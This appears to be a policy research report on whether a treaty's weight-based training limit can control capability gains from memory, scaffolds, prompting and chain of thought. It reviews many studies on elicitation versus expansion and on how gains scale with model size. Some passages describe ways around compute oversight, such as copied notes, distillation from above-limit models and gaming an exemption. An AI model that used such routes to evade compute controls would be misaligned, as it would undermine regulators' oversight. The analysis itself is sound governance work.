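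Lessons often carry over poorly even to new tasks of the same kind. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested six methods of producing skills on six benchmarks. In 21 of the 36 combinations, the skills raised scores on the practice tasks. Only five of those 21 kept the full gain on new tasks, while 13 kept part of it and three kept none. In one case, an edit changed a rule to create a summary file when the task required one into a rule to always create one, which raised the practice score by 5 points and lowered the score on new tasks by 5. The new tasks were of the same kind as the practice tasks, so that a skill learnt on spreadsheets was tested on other spreadsheets. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether such lessons would help with a different kind of work.

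### Memory over weeks and months

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as traders for 30 days in April and May 2026, using live market prices and simulated money. Every four hours, each model could search its notes, save new ones and trade. Each was compared with a matching version that had no persistent memory. Memory raised the final return by 2.9 percentage points for Grok-4.20 and 1.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It lowered the return by 1.3 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 1.5 for GPT-5.4 and 6.5 for Qwen3-Max.

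A month of trading is too short to separate skill from luck, so the records of how the models used their notes are more informative than the returns. They show that having a memory didn't guarantee that a model learnt from it. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but saved only one note all month, while Gemini-3.1-Pro saved 93 good notes and made the worst use of them.

Reports covering longer periods mostly describe memory becoming less useful. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) reports that personal assistants generally used their memory less reliably as the history grew from a week to three months, and often relied on outdated entries. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a software project that ran for months with an AI coding agent. The agent's notes preserved the plan but lost the reasons for it, and the agent proposed work that had already been done. None of these reports is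 a controlled test of whether a frozen model can keep improving for months.

### What this means for a weight-based definition

If a company deploys a model and lets it keep notes for six months, the system may become much better at its main task, as the banking agent did over four rounds. An inspector who compared the weights at the start and the end would find no difference, and none of this would count as training.

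Another company could store the same experience in weights. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that updates a small adapter while it works. Updating the adapter probably counts as training, although the updates are so light that they could stay below the draft agreement's threshold for approval. A weight-based definition would therefore treat the two systems differently, even if neither company needed approval.

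Supporters of the definition can point out that notes are easier to control than weights. An inspector can read them, and wiping the store returns the system to the state the developer originally tested. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) calls such an agent a "frozen novice", because its ability without the notes never changes. But this control depends on finding and deleting every copy, and a copy can improve another company's model without any training. In the banking experiment, Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points from notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, and Claude gained 7 from Mistral's. Notes don't always transfer this well, and Tablan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that copied notes can make the receiving model worse.

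### Would the improvement level off?

*Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a suitable way to measure this. The model's weights stay fixed while the agent practises and updates its store. At intervals, researchers freeze a copy of the store and test the agent on tasks it hasn't practised. They report every measurement, since performance can fall as well as rise. The paper's harder tests use stronger opponents in games, so a study relevant to a treaty would also need to test new kinds of work, including research tasks.

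The agent would have to practise on thousands of tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) uses sequences of 100 tasks, which a busy commercial service could complete in minutes. The tests also need to be large enough to detect slow progress. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of less than about five of AppWorld's 168 standard test tasks, or 3 percentage points, as noise, so a system that improved by 1 point a month could show no detectable improvement for three months.

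If the curve flattened, researchers could replace the agent's notes with expert-written ones. If performance then rose sharply, that would show that the model could still use better information and that its own note-taking was the limit. A new method of writing or selecting notes could then restart the improvement with the same weights. If expert notes made no difference, the model had probably gained about as much as it could from text alone on those tasks.

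## Do these methods draw out existing capability or add to it?

How much a limit on training can control depends partly on whether frozen-weight methods draw out abilities that training has already put into the weights or add new ones. Researchers call the first elicitation and the second expansion, and they usually tell them apart by counting solved tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses "elicitation" to mean more frequent success on tasks a system could already sometimes solve, and "expansion" to mean success on tasks it had not solved before.

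### What counts as an existing ability

The answer depends partly on whether "capability" refers to the weights alone or to the whole system. For example, retrieval can let a model answer questions about a newly announced security flaw by supplying the announcement. The weights could already process such a text, so in that sense retrieval only drew out an ability. But without the announcement, no prompt could have reliably produced the right answers, so the system as a whole can do something new.

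Whether a method appears to draw out existing capability or add to it also depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails a task 64 times, its true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, and a few hundred attempts might well produce a success. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. For a particular answer of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that would take around 10²⁵⁰ attempts. A claim that a method added capability therefore means little unless it includes the number of attempts.

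Scoring rules can also create apparent abilities. When Kim and colleagues asked which of two bands formed first, Qwen3-32B answered "Marcy Playground was formed first." The usual HotpotQA scoring marked this wrong because the expected answer was just the band's name. Under that rule, the model with 32 billion weights scored lower than an 8-billion-weight model from the same family. When the researchers switched to a scorer that accepts a correct answer inside a longer one, the larger model moved ahead. A scaffold that only shortened the answers would have looked like a large improvement under the old rule.

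### Better scaffolds compared with stronger models

Kim and colleagues used the automated Meta-Harness method to improve the scaffolds around several frozen models. They gave each system 64 or 128 attempts at every task. They compared the optimised scaffold with the original, and with a stronger system that kept the original scaffold but used a larger model or more reasoning.

LawBench, a legal test, requires the model to name the charges in a criminal case. The original scaffold showed gpt-oss-20b a sample of solved cases, while the optimised one fetched relevant cases from the same collection. The change raised the share of cases solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from 18.9% to 44.0%, which was 16.05 points above the larger gpt-oss-120b in the original scaffold. This lead had disappeared by the eleventh attempt. After 64 attempts, the small model had solved 56% of the cases at least once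 and the large model 60%.

The next table compares the tasks that gpt-oss-20b solved at least once in 64 attempts with each scaffold.

| Test | Solved with both scaffolds | Lost with the optimised one | Newly solved | Solved with neither | Change in pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 49 | 4 | 7 | 40 | +25.1 |
| Symptom2Disease (diagnosis from a description) | 198 | 5 | 3 | 6 | +2.6 |
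| USPTO (ingredients of a chemical reaction) | 25 | 3 | 7 | 65 | +3.4 |

Most of the LawBench gain was elicitation. The 49 cases that the model solved with both scaffolds account for 21.0 of the 25.1 points. But the model also solved seven cases that it had failed in all 64 earlier attempts. It got these right about two-thirds of the time on average, which added 4.6 points. Luck can't explain a change that large, so these cases are good evidence of expansion. On USPTO, the model also solved seven new tasks, but together they add only 0.19 points, or fewer than two successes in 64 attempts each. Successes that rare come and go by chance, so they are almost no evidence of expansion.

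Even on LawBench, the overall expansion was fragile. The optimised scaffold normally rebuilt its memory of solved cases for each round of attempts. When the researchers built the memory once and reused it, pass@1 hardly changed, but the number of cases solved at least once fell from 56 to 53, the original figure. An optimised scaffold for gpt-oss-120b also raised its pass@1 on LawBench, from 28.0% to 38.7%, but its pass@64 fell from 60% to 59%.

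### When the scaffold changes what the model can find

The three tests above give the model a fixed question and a fixed set of examples. On HotpotQA and AppWorld, the model's actions determine what information it receives, so a scaffold can help more.

One HotpotQA question requires an article about George Litto, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold searched once, then had Qwen3-8B write a second query, which only restated the question. None of the 128 runs found the article, and the model answered that the documents didn't mention the producer. The optimised scaffold had the model search for the linking name from the first search. It found the article in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

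With its existing weights, the model could already write a short search query and read an article. But access to information expanded what the system could do. Running the original scaffold another 128 times would probably not have revealed this added capability, because the same unhelpful query kept recurring.

That kind of gain was less common on hard questions. With 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% of the hard HotpotQA questions in its original scaffold and 70.7% to 73.2% in two optimised ones. Qwen3-32B solved 78.1% in the original scaffold. These percentages fit a set of 41 questions. If that was the size, Qwen3-8B solved one more question in the better optimised scaffold than in the original, and Qwen3-32B solved three more than Qwen3-8B in the original. Kim and colleagues examined all 40 scaffolds from one optimisation run, and none enabled Qwen3-8B to match Qwen3-32B on hard questions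 at any number of attempts.

The researchers then repeated the optimisation with more hard questions in the practice set. The share of hard questions that the small model solved in one attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%. The share it solved at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%, so even a scaffold aimed at hard questions made success more frequent without increasing how many the model could solve.

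On hard AppWorld tasks, the optimised scaffolds increased the share of tasks that gpt-oss-120b solved at least once. At a medium reasoning setting, that share was 82.5% in the original scaffold and 88.9% to 92.1% in the optimised ones. At a high reasoning setting, it was 92.1% in the original scaffold. The weights were the same throughout, so the comparison shows that one frozen-weight method can substitute for another, but not that solving more than 92.1% of the tasks would require more training.

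The larger model didn't always have higher coverage. With its own optimised scaffold, gpt-oss-20b solved 89.0% of all HotpotQA questions in 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for gpt-oss-120b with the original scaffold. The study covers only five main tests and a handful of mid-sized open models, so the shortfall on hard tasks needs testing on stronger systems before it can be treated as a general rule.

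A scaffold can also take abilities away. Kim and colleagues found that on three new tests, the optimised text-classification scaffold's pass@64 was 6, 8 and 11 points lower than the original's. They traced part of the problem to a rule that chose a prompt by counting the available labels and measuring their length. For bank customers' queries, the rule chose a prompt that allowed several labels, as LawBench requires. The model then gave two labels where the test accepted one, and failed even though one of them was right.

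Different scaffolds can make different tasks solvable with the same model. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five human-designed scaffolds on software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, while 184 were solved with at least one scaffold and only 52 with all five. The paper attributes the extra 37 issues to limits in the best scaffold. But five scaffolds also give the model five attempts at each issue, and five runs of the best one would probably have solved more than 147 too.

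### Problems that need written steps

Theorists have asked which problems a network could solve under ideal conditions. Suppose someone lines up five cups and rearranges them a thousand times. To find the final order, a model has to track the moves in sequence. A transformer that answers immediately has only as many sequential stages as it has layers, however many moves there are. If it writes down the order after every move, each pass through the network only has to handle one move.

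Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such steps add. For a problem of length n, let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) steps. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side contains every problem that a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The right side contains every problem it can solve with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of n, a transformer gains little. If the number grows in proportion to n, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed set of states, including the cups. If the number can grow as any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

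Without written steps, transformers stay within a much smaller class called TC⁰, which covers what fixed-depth circuits can compute. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results agree on this. The proof that written steps add power assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it, which is widely believed but unproven. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses slightly altered network layers and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens.

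Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed more realistic arithmetic, with every number rounded to a fixed number of bits. Under this assumption, T written steps let a transformer solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on several tasks, including combining rearrangements like those of the cups. Shallow networks learnt these tasks when they could write steps, but networks that couldn't needed far more layers or failed.

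These results are good evidence that written steps can do more than draw out an answer the network could have given immediately. But each theorem concerns what *some* transformer could do with suitable weights, and Li and colleagues trained their networks on the tasks they tested. An existing model told to write out its work may not be able to carry out each step correctly. The theorems also concern problems of unlimited length, so a deep enough network might solve the cup puzzle in one pass for any particular number of moves.

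### How far a prompt can steer fixed weights

Much of the theory of prompting concerns soft prompts, which replace words with lists of numbers that a developer can optimise freely. Prefix-tuning, a closely related method, inserts such numbers at every layer. Both methods leave the original weights unchanged, but a regulator might reasonably treat them like an adapter because training sets the inserted numbers.

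Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, examined what a prefix does to attention. When an attention layer processes a token, it gives a share of its attention to each earlier token and mixes their information in those proportions. If a prefix takes a share α, the result is

new output = (1 − α) × old output + α × contribution of the prefix

Suppose a token gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another. If the prefix takes half, the shares fall to 30% and 20%, still a ratio of 3 to 2. The prefix can push the output in a certain direction, but it can't make the layer give the second word more attention than the first. Petrov and colleagues concluded that such methods can elicit or combine existing skills but "cannot learn tasks requiring new attention patterns". In the later conference version, they softened this to "may not be able to learn"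 such tasks.

The restriction is tightest for a single layer with a fixed input. In a deep network, changing one layer's output changes the next layer's input, which can change that layer's attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly altered attention patterns in its experiments, and that longer prefixes altered them more, but that the prefixes still performed badly.

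A year later, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov et al., 2024) proved that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function if given a suitable prefix, which seems to contradict the first result. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) similarly proved that one transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. Such a transformer is like a computer's processor, which stays the same whatever program it runs.

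The two kinds of result are compatible because they concern different networks. The proofs of universality use weights designed for the purpose, while the limits apply to weights that training has already set. For example, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) takes a one-layer transformer with fixed weights and, under certain conditions, constructs a dataset of two examples that no prompt of any length can make the network reproduce.

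Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function if it gets the right soft prompt. Universality therefore reveals little about training. Hsu and Lai calculate a separate prompt for each function, so the information about the function is in the prompt, and it would be odd to say that the prompt had elicited an ability from random weights.

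Ordinary text prompts are more limited. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a counting argument. There are far fewer possible prompts of 100 tokens than possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and one prompt can make only a few answers likely for a given question. So no model can have a short prompt for every long answer. But most possible long answers are gibberish, and a useful one may follow a pattern that the model already produces easily.

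Yu and colleagues also proved that a short prompt has little effect on average over a very long answer. A prompt that is extremely long compared with the question and answer can make the model give the same answer to different questions that have the same length and last token. They conclude that prompts have no equivalent of the scaling law by which more data and weights improve a trained model. These proofs apply beyond some length that depends on the network, so they don't show how long a prompt is too long for a particular model. A system can also retrieve a few relevant notes from a growing store instead of putting the whole store into its prompt.

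What a model saw in training also limits what a prompt can do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as a predictor that starts with expectations from its training data and updates them as it processes a prompt. Suppose a network has learnt to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. After a prompt of ten heads, it will predict more heads. But after a prompt that strictly alternates heads and tails, it will predict the next flip as if the coin were fair, because each flip in its training data was independent of the one before. Genewein and colleagues argue that some limits of this kind can be overcome only by changing the weights. It is unclear how often the limit matters for a large language model, because its training text covers so many patterns and people can combine them in new ways.

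### Context as an implicit weight change

A model can pick up a new pattern from examples in its prompt, which looks a lot like learning. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that the effect of context can be reproduced exactly by a change to the model's weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight of 2, and the context changes that input from 1 to 1.5. The output rises from 2 to 3. Without the context, a weight of 3 would give the same output.

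For a full layer with a matrix of weights W, let a be the input without the context and a′ the input with it. The smallest change to W that has the same effect as the context is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This change affects the layer's response in one direction but not in any direction at right angles to it. In a simplified network with specially chosen weights, processing a set of examples is equivalent to one step of gradient-based training.

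The equivalence is a weak reason to call prompting a form of training. The computer never calculates ΔW, the stored weights stay the same, and the equivalent change differs from one token to the next. The equivalence also holds for any prompt, even in a network with random weights, so a rule based on it would count every message to a chatbot as a training run. Dherin and colleagues also tried approximating a prompt's effect with one fixed patch to the weights, so that the model no longer needed the prompt. Installing such a patch would change the stored weights, and a developer could do it with very little computation.

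### The same dispute about reinforcement learning

Methods that do change weights also raise the question of whether they draw out existing capability or add to it. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, compares a base model to a racing car's chassis and engine, and the training after pre-training to a team's aerodynamic work during the season, which can make the same car much faster. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour that pre-training had already made possible.

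Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

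Lucky guesses probably don't explain the base model's correct answers. The researchers read its solutions to 25 grade-school maths problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. The trained model's successful solutions tended to be ones the base model could already produce. By contrast, training a model on the output of a stronger one added new ways of reasoning.

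Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can do. Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied agents that use tools over several steps and found that the trained agent's advantage grew with the number of attempts. Fine-tuning on the same data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve, so Zhai attributes the gain to the agent's own exploration. Kim and colleagues cite another study that found broader coverage when valid reasoning was required as well as a correct answer. *CoScale-RL* (2026) mentions a claim that longer reinforcement learning can widen coverage, but describes this as difficult without a large set of worked solutions to train on.

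Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the type and amount of training. One of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained on only 12,000 problems for 832 steps, so its results are weak evidence about much longer runs. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, so its skill at Go can't have existed before training. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pre-training on an enormous amount of text, so it is hard to establish that the model lacked a skill beforehand.

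This weakens one argument for a weight-based definition, that the law can ignore scaffolds because they only elicit what training created. If reinforcement learning also mostly elicits existing capability, the same argument would exempt it, although the draft agreement restricts it. Kim and colleagues' results on LawBench resemble those of Yue and colleagues, with a large gain on the first attempt that shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Supporters of the definition need another reason to treat the methods differently, such as Scher and colleagues' argument that inspectors can check for training more easily than they can monitor use.

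### Does the distinction matter to a regulator?

For many risks, drawing out an existing capability matters as much as adding a new one. Someone who wants to cause harm gains little from a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts if each failure costs money or attracts attention. A scaffold that raises the success rate to 50% makes the same ability usable.

Making each step more reliable can also let a model complete longer tasks. Suppose an attack requires 50 steps in a row and the model can't recover from a mistake. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the attack succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If a better scaffold raises the rate per step to 98%, the attack succeeds 36% of the time. Someone who tested single steps would call this elicitation, but someone who tested whole attacks a few hundred times would almost certainly call it expansion.

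The distinction is more useful for deciding how to test a model. An evaluator can anticipate much of what elicitation could achieve by running the existing system many times. On LawBench, gpt-oss-20b solved 18.9% of cases in one attempt and 53% in 64, so an evaluator who saw the higher figure could have anticipated that a new scaffold could reach 44% in one attempt. Repeated runs would not have predicted the gains on the seven cases that the model had never solved, or on the question about George Litto. To find gains of that kind, evaluators have to try different tools, sources of information and search procedures. Even then, they can never be sure they have found the best prompt, because Yu and colleagues proved that finding it is computationally intractable in the worst case.

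Added capability on the hardest tasks is the greater concern for a treaty meant to keep anyone from reaching superintelligence. The flat results on hard HotpotQA questions support the case for a training limit, while the rise on hard AppWorld tasks weakens it modestly. Neither test resembles a long research project, where access to experiments, papers and earlier results could matter much more than it does in answering a question.

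A law that exempted methods because they "only elicit" existing capability would be hard to apply. It would have to specify the tasks, the original scaffold and the number of attempts that define what a model could already do. A company seeking the exemption could run the old system more times, since each additional task the system solved would count as existing capability.

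## How the gains depend on the size of the base model

A limit on training can also limit frozen-weight gains, but how well it does so depends on whether strong or weak models gain more. Davidson and colleagues considered it unclear how these gains change with training compute. Some later studies have found larger gains in strong models and others in weak models, partly because they measure gains differently.

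### Early methods that needed a strong model

Chain of thought began as a method for large models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models solved maths problems as examples, with or without written reasoning, then tested them on new problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MAWPS, an easier set.

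| Model | Weights | GSM8K, no reasoning | GSM8K, chain of thought | MAWPS, no reasoning | MAWPS, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | 43.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion (presumed) | 4.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion (presumed) | 15.6 | 46.9 | 72.7 | 87.1 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 26.2 | 30.5 |
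| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 61.8 | 80.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 79.2 | 93.3 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only models with about 100 billion weights or more. Their own results don't quite fit that threshold, since the 62-billion-weight PaLM tripled its score on GSM8K. On MAWPS, it also gained more points than the largest PaLM, which already scored 79.2% without the method.

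Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, made arithmetic mistakes and sometimes never reached an answer. Medium-sized models made subtler errors. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-weight PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM first converted the length to 48 inches and got the correct answer, 8.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) found a similar divide with a more ambitious method in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short program, the improver, that prompts a model for better versions of some code, scores them and returns the best. They then ran the improver on its own code, and each new version on itself. The main test was a puzzle in which a program must work out a hidden rule from strings of ones and zeros, some of them wrongly labelled.

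With GPT-4, the average score on the puzzle rose over one to three rounds. One of the resulting improvers also worked on tasks it had not practised, scoring 75% on a type of logic problem called 3-SAT, compared with 21% for the original improver. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%, and the average fell. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but wrote faulty code for them. One kind of change, replacing random pieces of text in a program, did little damage to short puzzle solutions but broke the longer improver. Mixtral, an open model, also made its improver worse, though more gradually. The experiment shows that the method needed a capable model, but the three models differ in too many ways besides size to tell how large one has to be.

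### Size, training compute and quality of training

The number of weights is only one reason the models of 2022 differed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts the threshold for chain of thought at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the draft agreement's limit for new models. By that measure, the limit would not have kept chain of thought from working. The survey *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022) suggests that the quality of the training data also matters, and that training on code may help a model reason in steps.

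A model's size is no longer a good guide to its training compute, because developers now train small models on far more text. Training a model with 4 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the training compute of GPT-3, which has about 40 times as many weights.

Developers also train small models on reasoning traces, or chains of thought, written by larger models. The small model can then imitate sound reasoning that it might never have produced after ordinary pre-training. In an early example from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, researchers fine-tuned a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations. This improved the model about as much as ten times more training compute would have, while using about 2.5% of the original compute.

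When a model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, its own training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. The draft agreement doesn't count the teacher's compute either, so a developer could use an existing model above 10²⁴ FLOP to write traces for a new model below the limit. For runs above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would at least see the training data and could refuse approval.

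### Eleven models in the same scaffold

The clearest recent evidence comes from optimisation modelling, in which a model reads a practical problem, such as scheduling deliveries at the lowest cost, and writes a program to solve it. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 versions of Alibaba's Qwen on 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks. In the baseline, the model wrote one program and could not revise it. In a scaffold called OptiCycle, the model could run code, read the output or error message and try again, for up to ten turns.

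| Model (weights in billions) | One program | OptiCycle | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6) | 0.1% | 0.0% | –0.1 |
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 2.9% | 13.3% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 50.3% | 62.7% | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 58.0% | 65.5% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 (14) | 17.5% | 67.0% | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (0.8) | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (2) | 0.2% | 11.1% | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (4) | 8.6% | 36.8% | 28.2 |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 46.5% | 65.2% | 18.7 |
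| Qwen3.5 (27) | 65.1% | 71.2% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.6 (27) | 66.5% | 72.5% | 6.0 |

According to the abstract, every model improved, but the smallest one did not. All the models with more than 1 billion weights improved. The old minimum of 100 billion weights for chain of thought therefore doesn't apply to this method, although this method also runs code, which helps the model in ways that chain of thought alone does not.

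In the Qwen3.5 series, the gain rises to a peak at 4 billion weights and then falls. The largest gain in the table, 49.5 points for the 14-billion-weight Qwen3, is hard to interpret because the scaffold may mostly have repaired a fault in the baseline. When it wrote only one program, that model did much worse than the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and Luo and colleagues don't explain why.

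Models of the same size also performed very differently. With one program, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 scored 50.3% and the newer Qwen3.5 of that size scored only 8.6%, though their settings may have differed. An 8-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from R1 scored 1.7% even with OptiCycle, compared with 65.5% for the Qwen3 of that size. Training on reasoning traces evidently doesn't guarantee that a small model can use a scaffold.

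With the OptiCycle scaffold, the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 matched the 27-billion-weight version running without it. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, the scaffold had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 3. When both used the scaffold, the larger model's lead shrank from 18.7 points to 6.0.

### A scaffold built for small models

Many scaffolds rely on the model to follow their command format and detect when it is stuck. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) compared four such scaffolds with Mingbird, which Wang and Huang designed for small models. The tasks required finished files, such as a cleaned data set or a report, which a program scored from 0 to 1.

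With a model of 0.75 billion weights, Mingbird scored 0.66 and the other four scaffolds scored between 0.01 and 0.19. With 4.7 billion weights, Mingbird scored 0.97 and the others between 0.15 and 0.89. Mingbird's lead over the second-best scaffold fell from 0.48 to 0.08, while the gap between the best and worst scaffolds grew from 0.65 to 0.82. One could argue from these results that scaffolds matter less for larger models, or that they matter more. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't settle the question with their four model sizes.

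The smallest model's score is also uncertain, because two repeats of the same set-up gave 0.50 and 0.43. But the experiment helps explain how a scaffold can raise a weak model's score. Mingbird has a rule that stops the model from repeating an action. Removing only that rule lowered the smallest model's score by 0.41 and left eight of 18 tasks without any of the required files. Mingbird's main idea was to check the files before letting the model finish, but this made no clear difference to the score.

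### Larger models and longer tasks

Among stronger models, the pattern depends on the task. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in both a minimal scaffold (mini-SWE-agent) and a more elaborate one (OpenCode). On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to existing software, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the advantage was small for the weakest, larger for the middle models and only 0.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

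On ProgramBench, where the agent must rebuild an entire program from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. It added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models on software repair, which would leave less for a scaffold to add on repair tasks. The models come from successive generations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of better training.

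Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted in advance that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that may require web searches or reading files. Contrary to the prediction, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus's score by up to 28 points. The predicted pattern appeared only on the easiest questions, and only in one version of the data.

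Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* that mid-strength models gained the most. They had one model write and update skills, prompts or memories from an agent's earlier attempts, and measured how much the agent improved. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus had little room to improve because it already solved most of the tasks. Qwen3-32B had more room, but it loaded the available instructions only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. When it did load them, it followed them less closely as a task went on.

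The model that wrote the updates mattered much less. A 9-billion-weight model wrote updates about as useful as those from Opus 4.6, whereas GPT-3.5 failed in the experiment by Zelikman and colleagues. The two results are compatible because writing down a missing step is easier than rewriting a program that must then rewrite itself.

A scaffold that depends on the model's own judgement can make a weak model perform worse. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviews each step before the system carries it out. The method's advantage over an optimised code scaffold grew with model capability across the four models tested. The weakest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good.

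These studies differ too much to give a single curve relating gains to model size, but they suggest a partial explanation for why the gains vary. Weak models gain when ordinary code does something for them, such as running a program or blocking a repeated action. Strong models gain more when the scaffold gives them long instructions, many tools or work to review, if the task is hard enough to leave room for improvement.

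### How one data set can show three patterns

The choice of measure can also create a pattern. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score without the method | Score with the method | Gain in points | Ratio of scores | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2% | 6% | 4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 10²³ | 10% | 28% | 18 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 10²⁴ | 40% | 70% | 30 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 95% | 15 | 1.2 | 10 |
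| 10²⁶ | 95% | – | – | – | – |

The gain in points peaks at 10²⁴ FLOP. As models get larger, the ratio of scores falls, which suggests that small models benefit most, but the CEG rises, which suggests that large models do. The CEG values depend on the assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute between rows. For example, the smallest model's improved score of 6% is halfway between its base score of 2% and the next model's 10%, so a base model would need 10²²·⁵ FLOP to match it. The CEG is therefore 10⁰·⁵, or about 3.2.

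The data can appear to show that the method needs a model of some minimum size. On a test of 50 tasks, the smallest model would go from one success to three. A researcher could easily attribute that gain to chance and report that the method starts working at 10²³ FLOP.

Real comparisons have the same problem. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o scores between 23.2% and 38.8% on a set of software repair tasks, depending on the scaffold, and Claude Opus scores between 73.2% and 77.6%. The difference is 15.6 points for GPT-4o and only 4.4 for Opus. But the best scaffold removes a similar share of each model's failures compared with the worst, 20% for GPT-4o and 16% for Opus. The Opus figures mix versions 4 and 4.5, so they don't hold the model fixed.

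A regulator mainly needs to know what score a permitted model can reach. Suppose that 70% on the invented test indicates a dangerous ability. Without the method, a model would need about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach that score, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave a margin. With the method, a model at the limit reaches 70%, so the limit fails whether the gain is larger or smaller for other models.

### If base models stay at the 2026 frontier

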